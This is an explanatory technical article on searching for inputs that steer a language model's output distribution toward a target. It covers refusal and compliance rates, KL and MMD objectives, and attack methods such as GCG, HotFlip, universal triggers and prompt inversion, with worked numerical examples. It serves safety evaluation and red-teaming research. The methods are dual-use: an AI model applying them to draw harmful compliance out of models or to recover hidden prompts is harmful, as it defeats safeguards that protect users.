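# Searching for inputs that make a model's output distribution match a chosen target

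## What does it mean to aim at an output distribution?

A large language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible continuation. For a fixed input, these probabilities make up the model's output distribution. The answer a user reads is one sample from that distribution, so the same input can produce a different answer the next time. In distribution-level search, a researcher first chooses a target distribution, then looks for an input that makes the model's output distribution match it, or that brings some statistic of the output distribution, such as the refusal rate, to a chosen value.

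Aiming at an output distribution may be useful for safety because a single answer can hide a model's faults. A model may refuse a dangerous request in the one answer a tester reads but comply in one answer out of a hundred. Other faults appear only across many answers. For example, one story about a male engineer is unremarkable, but a model that makes every engineer a man is biased. It is much less clear that searching for distributions exposes such faults better than older methods do. Few safety studies aim at a fully specified distribution, and most of the relevant evidence comes from related objectives, such as the expected harm of an answer or the behaviour rate (the share of sampled answers that show a given behaviour).

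### Three levels of output distribution

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input $x$, the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$q(v \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{v' \in V} \exp(z_{v'}/\tau)}$$

Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature $\tau$. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, higher values even out the probabilities, and values near 0 give almost all the probability to the top token. This next-token distribution is the easiest to study because anyone who can see the scores can compute it exactly after one pass through the model. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) use next-token distributions as their targets in *Distribution Prompting*.

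A longer answer comes from repetition: the software draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Computing the probability of one given answer takes little compute, but doing so for every possible answer is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ answers of just twenty tokens. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, conclude that in practice the only way to learn about this distribution is to sample from it.

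Safety questions mostly concern a third level, the distribution of some property of the answer: whether it refuses, or which gender it gives a character. Let a function $f$ put every answer into a category. The probability of category $c$ is the total probability of all the answers in it:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, f(y) = c} P(y \mid x)$$

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses this sum for simple outcomes such as coin flips, where $f$ is a small program that extracts the stated outcome from the text. For harm, $f$ is usually a judge, a person or second model that scores each answer. Nobody can evaluate the sum directly, so testers estimate it by sampling answers and counting the results.

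Any mistakes $f$ makes then carry over into the count. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked a model for stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. They drew 20 stories for each combination of prompt, training stage and temperature, and used a second model to label the gender. On a separate set of stories where the prompt stated the gender, the label matched it 90.5% of the time. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) instead inferred gender from the main character's name, in 75 separately generated stories per occupation and model. Names can also be the property of interest. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that "Elias" appears in 26.5% of about 20,000 model-written stories, though a reader would see nothing odd about the name in a single story. That figure pools several models, so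 it is not the output distribution of any one input.

It matters whether a target is a distribution over next tokens, whole answers or meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three answers with one meaning. A model could spread its probability evenly over the three wordings and still put all of it on that one meaning. A first token such as "I" can begin either a refusal or a full set of instructions, so matching the next-token distribution exactly may not determine how the whole answer behaves.

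### From one bad answer to a chosen distribution

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Red teams often search for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

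Most automated red-teaming is single-output search: the tester optimises an input until the model gives one particular output, or one harmful answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, a paper on image generators, write the task down formally. A system $G$ turns each prompt $x$ into an image $G(x)$, an ideal classifier $\mathcal{O}$ returns 1 if the image is unsafe, and the red team wants prompts from the set

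$$\{x : \mathcal{O}(G(x)) = 1\}.$$

They also reduce existing methods to a common loop: start from a seed prompt, score the image, alter the prompt, and stop once the score passes a threshold. This notation gives each prompt exactly one output. If a prompt yields an unsafe image one time in twenty, it is unclear whether it belongs in the set, and whether the loop stops on it depends on chance.

Distribution-level search replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a distance between two distributions. Wang and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and use gradient-based methods to find an input $x$ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a target $p$ and the output distribution $q$:

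$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The order of the arguments matters. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{output})$ grows without limit when the model gives almost no probability to an outcome that the target includes, so it suits a search where the main concern is missing outcomes. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{output} \,\|\, \text{target})$ grows without limit when the model produces outcomes the target rules out, which makes it the better choice when stray outcomes are the concern.

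Single-output search is a special case. If the target puts all its probability on one output $y^*$, every other term is zero and the divergence is $-\ln q(y^*)$, so minimising it means making that output as likely as possible. A general target also specifies how much probability each of the other outputs should have.

A searcher can also aim at a single statistic. The commonest is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

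$$H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, $\ln k$, when $k$ outcomes are equally likely. Three equally likely wordings of "Paris" have an entropy of 1.10 nats when counted as separate outcomes, but zero when grouped by meaning. Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome has which probability. A model that refuses 60% of the time, hedges 30% and complies 10% has the same entropy as one that refuses 10%, hedges 30% and complies 60%, although the difference matters greatly for safety.

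### A worked example: refuse, hedge, comply

Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request with one of only three tokens, which stand for refusing, hedging (partial help with warnings) and complying. A tester has two phrasings of the request, input A and input B, and a target distribution that describes a nearly undecided model.

| | Refuse | Hedge | Comply | Greedy answer | At least one compliance in 50 samples | Entropy (nats) | KL(target‖output) (nats) |
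|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | refuse | about 39% | 0.11 | 1.27 |
| Input B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | refuse | 99.5% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Target | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | refuse | over 99.99% | 1.04 | 0 |

Many tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer per input. Under greedy decoding A and B look the same, since the model refuses both. They come apart once someone samples. If one draw complies with probability $p$, then $n$ independent draws all fail to comply with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one compliance is

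$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

The probability of getting the harmful answer at least once in 50 draws is $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$ for A and $1 - 0.90^{50} \approx 0.995$ for B. A user who presses "regenerate" about that many times will almost certainly get the harmful answer from B and has a fair chance of getting it from A.

The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the judge flags at least one sampled answer, so by the formula it depends on the number of samples and means little without it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine an evaluation that drew 392 answers per request. With that many draws, a request with a 1% chance of success per draw succeeds at least once with probability 0.98. They object to comparing such a figure with one from a method that got a single draw per request, since the two rates measure different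 things. How much greedy and sampled tests differ on real models has to be measured. The paper also shows how a judge's errors affect the rate. In the example, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would produce a measured compliance rate of 1% for an input that never leads to compliance, which is the correct rate for A.

The divergence column comes from the same three numbers per row. For A,

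$$0.50 \ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.98} + 0.25 \ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.01} + 0.25 \ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.01} \approx -0.336 + 0.805 + 0.805 \approx 1.27.$$

Nearly all of the distance comes from the two outcomes that A almost never produces. For B, the three terms are about −0.091, −0.046 and 0.229, which sum to 0.09. A distribution-level search with this target would therefore rank B far above A, while a greedy test would rank them equally.

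A smaller divergence doesn't mean that an input is more dangerous. A third input with probabilities (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) has a divergence of 0.14 from the target, which makes it a worse match than B, yet the model complies with it five times as often as with B. The search only looks for inputs that match the target, so researchers have to justify their choice of target separately.

The output distribution also depends on temperature. Raising it from 1 to 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales, which increases compliance on A from 1% to about 8% for the same input. A claim that an input produces a particular distribution is therefore incomplete without the sampling settings.

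Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and at that length the greedy answer may not belong to the most likely category. Suppose the first token is "Sure" with probability 0.4, "Sorry" with 0.3 and "Unfortunately" with 0.3, and that "Sure" always leads to compliance while the other two always lead to a refusal. Greedy decoding picks "Sure" and produces a compliant answer, but 60% of sampled answers are refusals.

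*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports real data comparable to the table. Larsen sampled 20 answers to each of 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and had a judge model label each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 68% of the prompts got the same label all 20 times. Labels for the other prompts were mixed. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 compliances, which is fairly close to the target above. These counts are rough because the sample is small and mixes four temperatures, each with its own distribution. Even at temperature 0, the labels changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. Larsen attributes this to hardware rounding and noise in the judge. Across all prompts, the Llama model refused 83.1% of the time, gave partial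 help 10.9% of the time and complied 5.9% of the time. These rates are averages over many inputs, and no single prompt has to produce the same distribution.

Finding no harmful answers in a small sample is also weak evidence that an input is safe. Fifty draws from A contain none about 60% of the time. Scholten and colleagues propose reporting an upper confidence bound on the probability of a harmful answer instead of the raw count. For zero harmful answers in 50 draws, their 95% upper bound is about 5.8%, so the tester can't distinguish A from an input several times as likely to produce one.

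### Activities with similar names

Asking a model to state percentages differs from sampling it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split correctly but gave the same answer in all 200 calls when asked to draw from that split. Distribution-level search also differs from retraining a model to match a distribution, because it changes only the input and not the model's weights. Arabi and colleagues retrain the model, as do Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) in *MaD-RL*, who use several divergences, including both directions of KL.

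Aiming at an output distribution is most easily confused with red-teaming methods that learn a distribution over attack prompts. Li and colleagues train a generator of varied unsafe prompts for image systems. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) train a generator to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, the expected toxicity of the victim model's answers. They call this "distribution matching", but the distribution they match is over inputs. Suppose A and B were the only prompts available and the reward were the chance of compliance. A perfectly trained generator would send A one time in eleven and B ten times in eleven, but the victim model's output distribution for each prompt would stay as it is in the table.

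## How are the target set and the input found?

A distribution-level search needs an objective, which is a number that shrinks as the output distribution gets closer to the target, and a procedure for changing the input to reduce that number. The objective limits which procedures can be used, because some objectives can be computed exactly in one pass through the model, while others need thousands of sampled answers for a rough estimate.

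### Five kinds of objective

In the table, $q_x$ is the model's output distribution for input $x$. This distribution can be over tokens, whole answers or categories of answer. The searcher minimises the quantity in the middle column.

| Target | Quantity to minimise | What the searcher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A full next-token distribution $p$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_x)$ | a probability for every token |
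| The output distribution of a reference prompt $x^*$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q_{x^*} \,\Vert\, q_x)$ | the prompt, or answers sampled from it |
| An expected value $G^*$ of a score $U$ | $(\mathbb{E}[U(y)] - G^*)^2$ | a scoring rule and a number |
| A share $s^*$ of answers with some property | $(P(c \mid x) - s^*)^2$ | a judge and a rate |
| Distance from a reference distribution $r$ | $-D(r, q_x)$ | the reference and a distance $D$ |

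A full next-token target is too long to write by hand, since even a model as small as GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so Wang and colleagues generate theirs. They start from random scores, choose an entropy $h$, and adjust the scores by gradient descent on $(H(p) - h)^2$ until the resulting distribution $p$ has roughly that entropy. Distributions with the same entropy can still have very different shapes, which they show by comparing one that Llama 3.2 1B produces after the words "I love" with one from their own procedure. For some targets they therefore add a term that concentrates probability on a few "outlier" tokens, as language models usually do.

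A reference prompt can define the target without anyone having to write down probabilities. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) use the model's distribution over whole answers to an ordinary prompt as the target, then search for a different prompt that reproduces it.

Often the searcher wants to maximise a single number rather than match a distribution. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) defines elicitation as finding the prompt that maximises the expected value of a score $U$ over the model's continuations. The toxicity reward that Kwon and colleagues use has the same form. An expected score is an average weighted by the output probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability is on the best-scoring answer. Even if the score is an answer's log-probability under a target distribution, as in one of Baker and colleagues'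 objectives, the ideal output is the target's single most likely answer. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{output} \,\Vert\, \text{target})$ contains the same term with its sign reversed, but it also subtracts the output's entropy, so its minimum is the target itself.

A behaviour rate is the expected value of a score that is 1 when an answer shows the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose the target is 50% compliance, and the searcher computes a loss for each answer separately, as the squared distance between its score and 0.5. Both possible scores are 0.5 away from the target, so every input gets a loss of 0.25, whether the model never complies, always complies or complies half the time. To aim at a rate, the searcher has to average the scores before comparing them with the target.

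The last objective in the table has no destination. The searcher takes the model's usual output distribution as the reference and looks for an input that moves the output far away from it. $\mathrm{KL}(r \,\Vert\, q_x)$ suits this badly, because losing any one outcome in $r$, however rare, makes it infinite. The total variation distance, which Arabi and colleagues use to measure sampling errors, never exceeds 1:

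$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If input B from the earlier example is the reference (refuse 0.60, hedge 0.30, comply 0.10), an input that always leads to compliance is 0.90 away from it, and one that always leads to refusal is 0.40 away. The distance includes shifts toward refusal as well as toward compliance, so a large distance doesn't by itself mean that the answers became less safe.

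### Which distance to use

The direction of KL matters most when no input reaches the target exactly. Suppose the target is 0.49 refuse, 0.02 hedge and 0.49 comply, and the searcher has found two inputs. One produces all three responses equally often, and the other produces them with probabilities 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02.

| | $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\Vert\, \text{output})$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\text{output} \,\Vert\, \text{target})$ |
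|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Nearly always refuses | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The even input scores better than the lopsided one in the first column, because the lopsided input almost never leads to compliance. The even input scores worse in the second column because it leads to hedging a third of the time. The second column would mislead a tester who wants to know whether the model can be brought to comply half the time.

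The two directions of KL divergence also require different information. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\Vert\, \text{output})$ requires samples from the target and the model's log-probabilities for them, while $\mathrm{KL}(\text{output} \,\Vert\, \text{target})$ requires samples from the model and a target probability for any output the model produces.

Either way, KL needs a complete target, and a searcher may only want, say, half the answers to be refusals and the average answer to be 200 words long. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, had this difficulty in a different problem. They delete or duplicate training observations to steer a statistical model's conclusions, whereas a prompt search changes the input, but the mathematics carries over. They replace KL with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from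 a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two outcomes are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The formula compares the similarity of draws within each distribution with their similarity across the two. With some kernels, known as characteristic kernels, the result is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. But the searcher can also pick features $h_1, \dots, h_m$ of an outcome and use the kernel $k(y,z) = \sum_j h_j(y)\,h_j(z)$. The distance then simplifies to

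$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left(\mathbb{E}_P[h_j] - \mathbb{E}_Q[h_j]\right)^2,$$

so the target is just a list of $m$ averages.

Target averages for chosen features can replace a full target distribution when the searcher would accept any distribution with those averages. If the only feature is compliance and its target rate is 0.25, a model that refuses the other 75% of the time and one that hedges the other 75% both get a distance of zero. Adding refusal as a feature separates them. If every response either complies, refuses or hedges, the compliance and refusal rates determine the whole distribution.

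### Why copying a prompt is a maximum-likelihood problem

Matching a reference prompt looks hard, because the target is a distribution over an astronomical number of possible answers. Melamed and colleagues show that a modest sample of answers is enough to run the search. Written as an expectation over answers $d$ drawn from the reference prompt, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_{x^*} \,\Vert\, q_x) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim q_{x^*}}[\log P(d \mid x^*)] - \mathbb{E}_{d \sim q_{x^*}}[\log P(d \mid x)].$$

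The first expectation doesn't contain $x$, so no choice of $x$ can change it. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the second expectation. Replacing that expectation with an average over $n$ sampled answers gives

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid x).$$

The input is the prompt that makes the sampled answers most likely. Finding it is maximum-likelihood estimation, with the prompt as the unknown parameter.

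The three-response example illustrates the equivalence. Suppose eight answers from the reference prompt are four refusals, two hedges and two compliances, the same proportions as the earlier target. Their log-likelihood is $-18.50$ under input A, which gives the three responses probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and $-9.06$ under input B. The difference is 1.18 per answer, which equals the difference between the two inputs' divergences from the target, 1.27 and 0.09.

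The searcher needs the reference answers, but needs the reference prompt only to compute the value of the divergence. Melamed and colleagues use 100 answers per prompt. A search can overfit to a sample that small, so in their soft-prompt experiments they measure the final divergence on a separate set of 100 answers. They also cite Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, as a reason for using KL. But the bound is uninformative above 2 nats, and many of the divergences they report for whole answers are larger.

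### Gradient descent on soft prompts

A language model's first layer converts each token into a vector, its embedding. A soft prompt skips this step and supplies vectors directly. Because vectors can change by tiny amounts, the objective is a smooth function of the input, and ordinary gradient descent can optimize the input.

For a next-token target at temperature 1, the derivative of $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ with respect to the score of token $v$ is $q_v - p_v$, the token's excess probability. For input B and the earlier target (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), the excesses are 0.10 for refusing, 0.05 for hedging and −0.15 for complying, so a descent step should lower the first two scores and raise the third. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in neural networks, uses these values to compute a gradient for each input vector, and the optimiser moves each vector a short distance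 in the direction opposite to its gradient.

Wang and colleagues do this with five input vectors for up to 500 rounds, stopping early after 20 rounds without improvement. They repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the lowest loss, since the starting point can make a large difference. That loss is an upper bound on the best achievable one, so a failed search doesn't prove that the target is unreachable.

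The drawback of soft prompts is that nobody can type them into a chatbot. Wang and colleagues also test hybrid prompts, in which some positions must hold real tokens and the others are unrestricted.

### Token swaps by linear approximation

A hard prompt of $n$ tokens has $|V|^n$ possible values, and gradient descent can't search them directly because there are no intermediate values between tokens. Trying every possible change to one token in a 20-token prompt for GPT-2 would take about a million forward passes.

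Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a much cheaper way to rank the changes. They represent each symbol as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that symbol's position and 0 everywhere else. Swapping symbol $a$ for symbol $b$ turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so to a first approximation the loss changes by

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}.$$

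One forward and one backward pass give all these derivatives, for every position and every replacement. To make several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the $b$ best partial solutions at each stage. A search for $r$ changes takes on the order of $br$ passes, compared with $brL|V|$ for exact evaluation of a text of length $L$. HotFlip mostly changed single characters to mislead a news classifier. This meant increasing the loss, whereas a search for a target decreases it.

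Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, applied the idea to embeddings. For each position $i$ they look for the token whose embedding $e'$ minimises

$$(e' - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i} L.$$

Scoring replacement tokens this way takes one dot product per vocabulary token, which is less compute than a forward pass. They worked through the positions from left to right, using beam search to compare the leading candidates by their actual loss. For text generation, they optimised against a set of target texts, because no single text could naturally continue every user's input. Thirty hand-written examples worked about as well as a larger collection. Wang and colleagues used the same token-replacement rule for their hard prompts, with KL divergence as the loss.

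But a linear approximation is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. So the replacement with the lowest estimated loss may increase the true loss.

### Auditing as a search over inputs and outputs

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, gave an early general statement of auditing as an optimisation problem. The auditor defines a score $\varphi(x, o)$ for a pair of input and output. For example, the score might be high when the input is French and the output is English. The problem is then

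$$\max_{x,\,o} \; \varphi(x, o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = o,$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's greedy answer. Since the search chooses the output as well as the input, the auditor can describe a kind of failure without knowing which answer will exhibit it.

The constraint provides no gradient, because the greedy answer switches abruptly from one token to another. Jones and colleagues therefore drop it and maximise $\varphi(x, o) + \lambda \log P(o \mid x)$. If $P(o \mid x)$ is above 0.5, $o$ must be the greedy answer, because every token in it has more than half the probability at its position. They found that the constraint often holds at much lower probabilities too.

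ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent) changes one token at a time in either the input or the output. The gradient of the log-probability at an output token reflects the token's effect on later tokens but not how likely the token itself is to follow the earlier text, so it is zero for the last output token. ARCA therefore computes that likelihood exactly for every candidate token, using one forward pass. It estimates the rest of the objective linearly, averaging estimates made at several randomly chosen tokens because an estimate made at a single token is less accurate for candidates far from it. It then computes the true objective for the $k$ candidates with the highest estimates and keeps the best one. On GPT-2 and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), ARCA found more examples of the target behaviours than the earlier optimisers AutoPrompt and GBDA.

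This formulation does not measure the rate of a behaviour. A pair satisfies the constraint whether the model gives that answer nine times in ten or only slightly more often than the alternatives. An auditor who needs to distinguish these cases has to score the output distribution itself.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

The most widely used token search is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It uses gradients only to draw up a shortlist and makes the final choice on the true loss:

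1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position that the search may change.
2. For each position, list the $k$ replacement tokens with the best linear estimates.
3. Build $B$ candidate prompts, each with one randomly chosen replacement from these lists.
4. Run the model on all $B$ candidates, keep the one with the lowest loss, and start again.

AutoPrompt is almost the same as GCG, except that it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. This made it much less successful in a test of making the chatbot Vicuna reproduce given strings exactly, where AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the strings and GCG for 88%.

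Zou and colleagues use the loss $-\log P(o^* \mid x)$ for a single target text $o^*$, which makes their attack a single-output search. But the four steps work with any loss that has a gradient. Melamed and colleagues use GCG to maximize the likelihood of their 100 reference answers, starting from a prompt that GPT-4 suggests after reading those answers. For about 90% of prompts, this gives a closer match than starting from arbitrary tokens.

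In *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025), the target is the set of next-token distributions that an unknown original input produced, so it is certain to be reachable. The paper's algorithm, SODA, gives each position a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The loss is the sum of the distances between the candidate's next-token distributions and the target distributions. After every step, SODA checks whether the top-weighted tokens already reproduce the target as a hard prompt, and it periodically resets itself to escape dead ends. On a 33-million-parameter model, it recovered the exact original for 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens, four times as many as the next-best method.

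### When the objective is an average over samples

Expected scores and behaviour rates are harder to differentiate, because changing the input changes which answers the model produces and not the score of any given answer. Let $\mu(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,U(y)$ be the expected score. Its gradient is $\sum_y U(y)\,\nabla P(y \mid x)$, and since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$,

$$\nabla \mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\left[U(y)\,\nabla \log P(y \mid x)\right].$$

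The searcher can therefore sample some answers, compute the gradient of each answer's log-probability with respect to the input vectors, and average these gradients, weighting each by its answer's score. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. It doesn't need the derivative of $U$, so the score can come from a judge model or a person.

*Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) points out that the estimator is noisy. The problem is worse when the behaviour is rare. If compliance scores 1 and everything else scores 0, most batches of 50 answers to input A contain no compliance, so the gradient estimated from them is exactly zero.

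Dang-Nhu and colleagues got better results from reparametrisation. Their forecasting models output a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ for the next value, so a sample is $y = m + s\eta$, where $\eta$ is random noise that doesn't depend on the input. For a fixed $\eta$, the sample is a smooth function of the input, and so is any smooth statistic of the sample. Text tokens are discrete, so they can't vary smoothly with the input. The usual workaround is the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces each random choice of a token with a smooth mixture of tokens. GBDA applies this trick to the tokens it searches over.

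Aiming at a particular value brings in a further complication. The gradient of $(\mu(x) - G^*)^2$ is

$$2\,(\mu(x) - G^*)\,\nabla \mu(x),$$

a product of two expectations. If both estimates come from the same samples, their errors are correlated, and the product is wrong on average. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, solve this by drawing a separate batch of samples for each factor.

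Separate batches are not enough when one expectation sits inside another. A Bayesian model averages its predictions over many plausible parameter settings $\gamma$, so the probability of an outcome $y$ is already an expectation, $\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\pi(y \mid x, \gamma)]$. KL takes the logarithm of that probability, and the gradient contains a ratio:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\nabla \pi(y \mid x, \gamma)]}{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\pi(y \mid x, \gamma)]}\right]$$

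Here $y$ comes from the target distribution. Using a sample average as the denominator biases the result. Suppose $y$ has probability 0.1 under one parameter setting and 0.5 under another, and the two settings are equally likely. The true average is 0.3, and its reciprocal is 3.33. A searcher who draws one setting at a time gets a reciprocal of 10 half the time and 2 half the time, which averages 6. Repeating this a million times only estimates 6 more precisely. Averaging more draws before taking the reciprocal reduces the bias but never fully removes it. The expected result is 4.67 with two draws and 3.88 with four.

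Arce and colleagues remove the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo, which treats the correct answer as a crude estimate plus an infinite series of corrections. In the example, the series is $6 - 1.33 - 0.79 - \dots = 3.33$. The algorithm picks one term at random, estimates only that term, and divides it by the probability of picking it. On average, the result equals the sum of the whole series, so the estimate is unbiased. Each correction takes twice as many draws as the one before, so the algorithm picks later ones less often. To limit noise, it uses a single set of draws for each correction, which is the full set's estimate minus the mean of its two halves' estimates.

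Most language-model targets don't involve nested expectations, because the searcher can compute the probability of a given token or answer exactly. Nested expectations arise when the target is a KL divergence over categories of answer, or over the final answers of a model that first writes out its reasoning, because both kinds of probability are averages over many texts.

Baker and colleagues avoid most of this sampling by using models with a known structure. They train small transformers on sequences from many random processes, so each prediction is a mixture of the predictions from the processes that could have produced the prompt, weighted by Bayes' rule. For example, a model could be trained on flips of two equally common coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. After three heads and three tails, both coins are equally likely, so the next flip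 has a 50% chance of heads. After six heads, the 80% coin is 4,096 times as likely as the 20% coin, so the chance of heads is almost 80%. Finding a prompt for a target then means finding flips that put the right weight on each coin.

The method samples from the model once, with no prompt, to estimate which processes it has learned. It then optimises the prompt by reweighting those samples, without running the model again, and can reuse them for any number of objectives. It did much better than GCG on one type of model with six-token prompts, but GCG was as good or better in several other settings. It is unclear how well the method would work on a chatbot, whose training data has no such tidy structure.

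### How much access the search needs

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, distinguish between access to gradients, to numerical scores such as log-probabilities, and to text alone. Soft prompts, HotFlip, ARCA, GCG and SODA all need gradients, so in practice they need a model whose weights are available. Melamed and colleagues work around this by searching for prompts on an open model and then trying them on closed ones.

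Some services report log-probabilities for only the $k$ most likely tokens. A searcher can treat all the other tokens as one outcome, but this can lower the measured divergence and never raise it. In the three-response example, merging "hedge" and "comply" reduces input B's divergence from 0.09 to 0.02.

To test how much such partial information helps, Skapars and colleagues varied how many scores were available for each token of the unknown input's output, and recorded how often SODA recovered that input exactly. The inputs were random and shorter than four tokens.

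| Scores visible per output token | Recovered from 1 output token | Recovered from 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7% | 16.7% |
| Top 1 | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Top 10 | 34.7% | 89.3% |
| Top 100 | 91.8% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 94.1% |

A hundred scores carry almost as much information as the full distribution, and a longer output makes up for much of the missing information. SODA used the model's gradients throughout, so these figures show the effect of knowing only part of the target, not of searching on a closed model. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) also uses log-probabilities, but trains a second model to predict the hidden prompt from them. It can compress the distributions because a transformer's possible outputs are only a small part of the space of all distributions.

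A searcher who sees only the model's text can estimate behaviour rates and other averages, but not the probability of a particular long answer, because that answer will probably never appear twice. The searcher therefore can't use KL over whole answers, and has to use rates or an MMD on a few features instead. The search then consists of changing the input and keeping the changes that help. Zhang and colleagues decide which changes to keep by having the target model itself compare two candidate inputs.

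### What the search costs

| Method | Input it finds | Model runs per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on a soft prompt | vectors | one forward and one backward pass |
| Linear token swaps (HotFlip, Wallace and colleagues) | tokens | one forward and one backward pass, plus more for beam search |
| ARCA | tokens, with a matching output | one forward pass and one batched backward pass, plus $k$ forward passes |
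| GCG | tokens | one forward and one backward pass, plus $B$ forward passes |
| Score-function gradient | vectors, or a shortlist of tokens | one generated answer and one backward pass per sample |
| Baker and colleagues' reweighting | tokens | none after the initial sampling |

These counts assume that one forward pass is enough to compute a candidate's loss, which is true for a next-token target. With 500 candidates per step, GCG then needs 500 forward passes per step. If the target is a sample of 100 reference answers, GCG has to score all 100 for each candidate, or 50,000 answers per step.

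Measuring behaviour rates takes even more compute, because the model has to generate new answers for every candidate prompt instead of scoring existing ones. The estimates are also imprecise. When rates are near 10%, it takes about 7,200 answers per prompt for a difference of one percentage point to be twice its standard error. A search that keeps the best of 500 noisy estimates will tend to select prompts that scored well partly by chance, so the final rate should be estimated from fresh samples.

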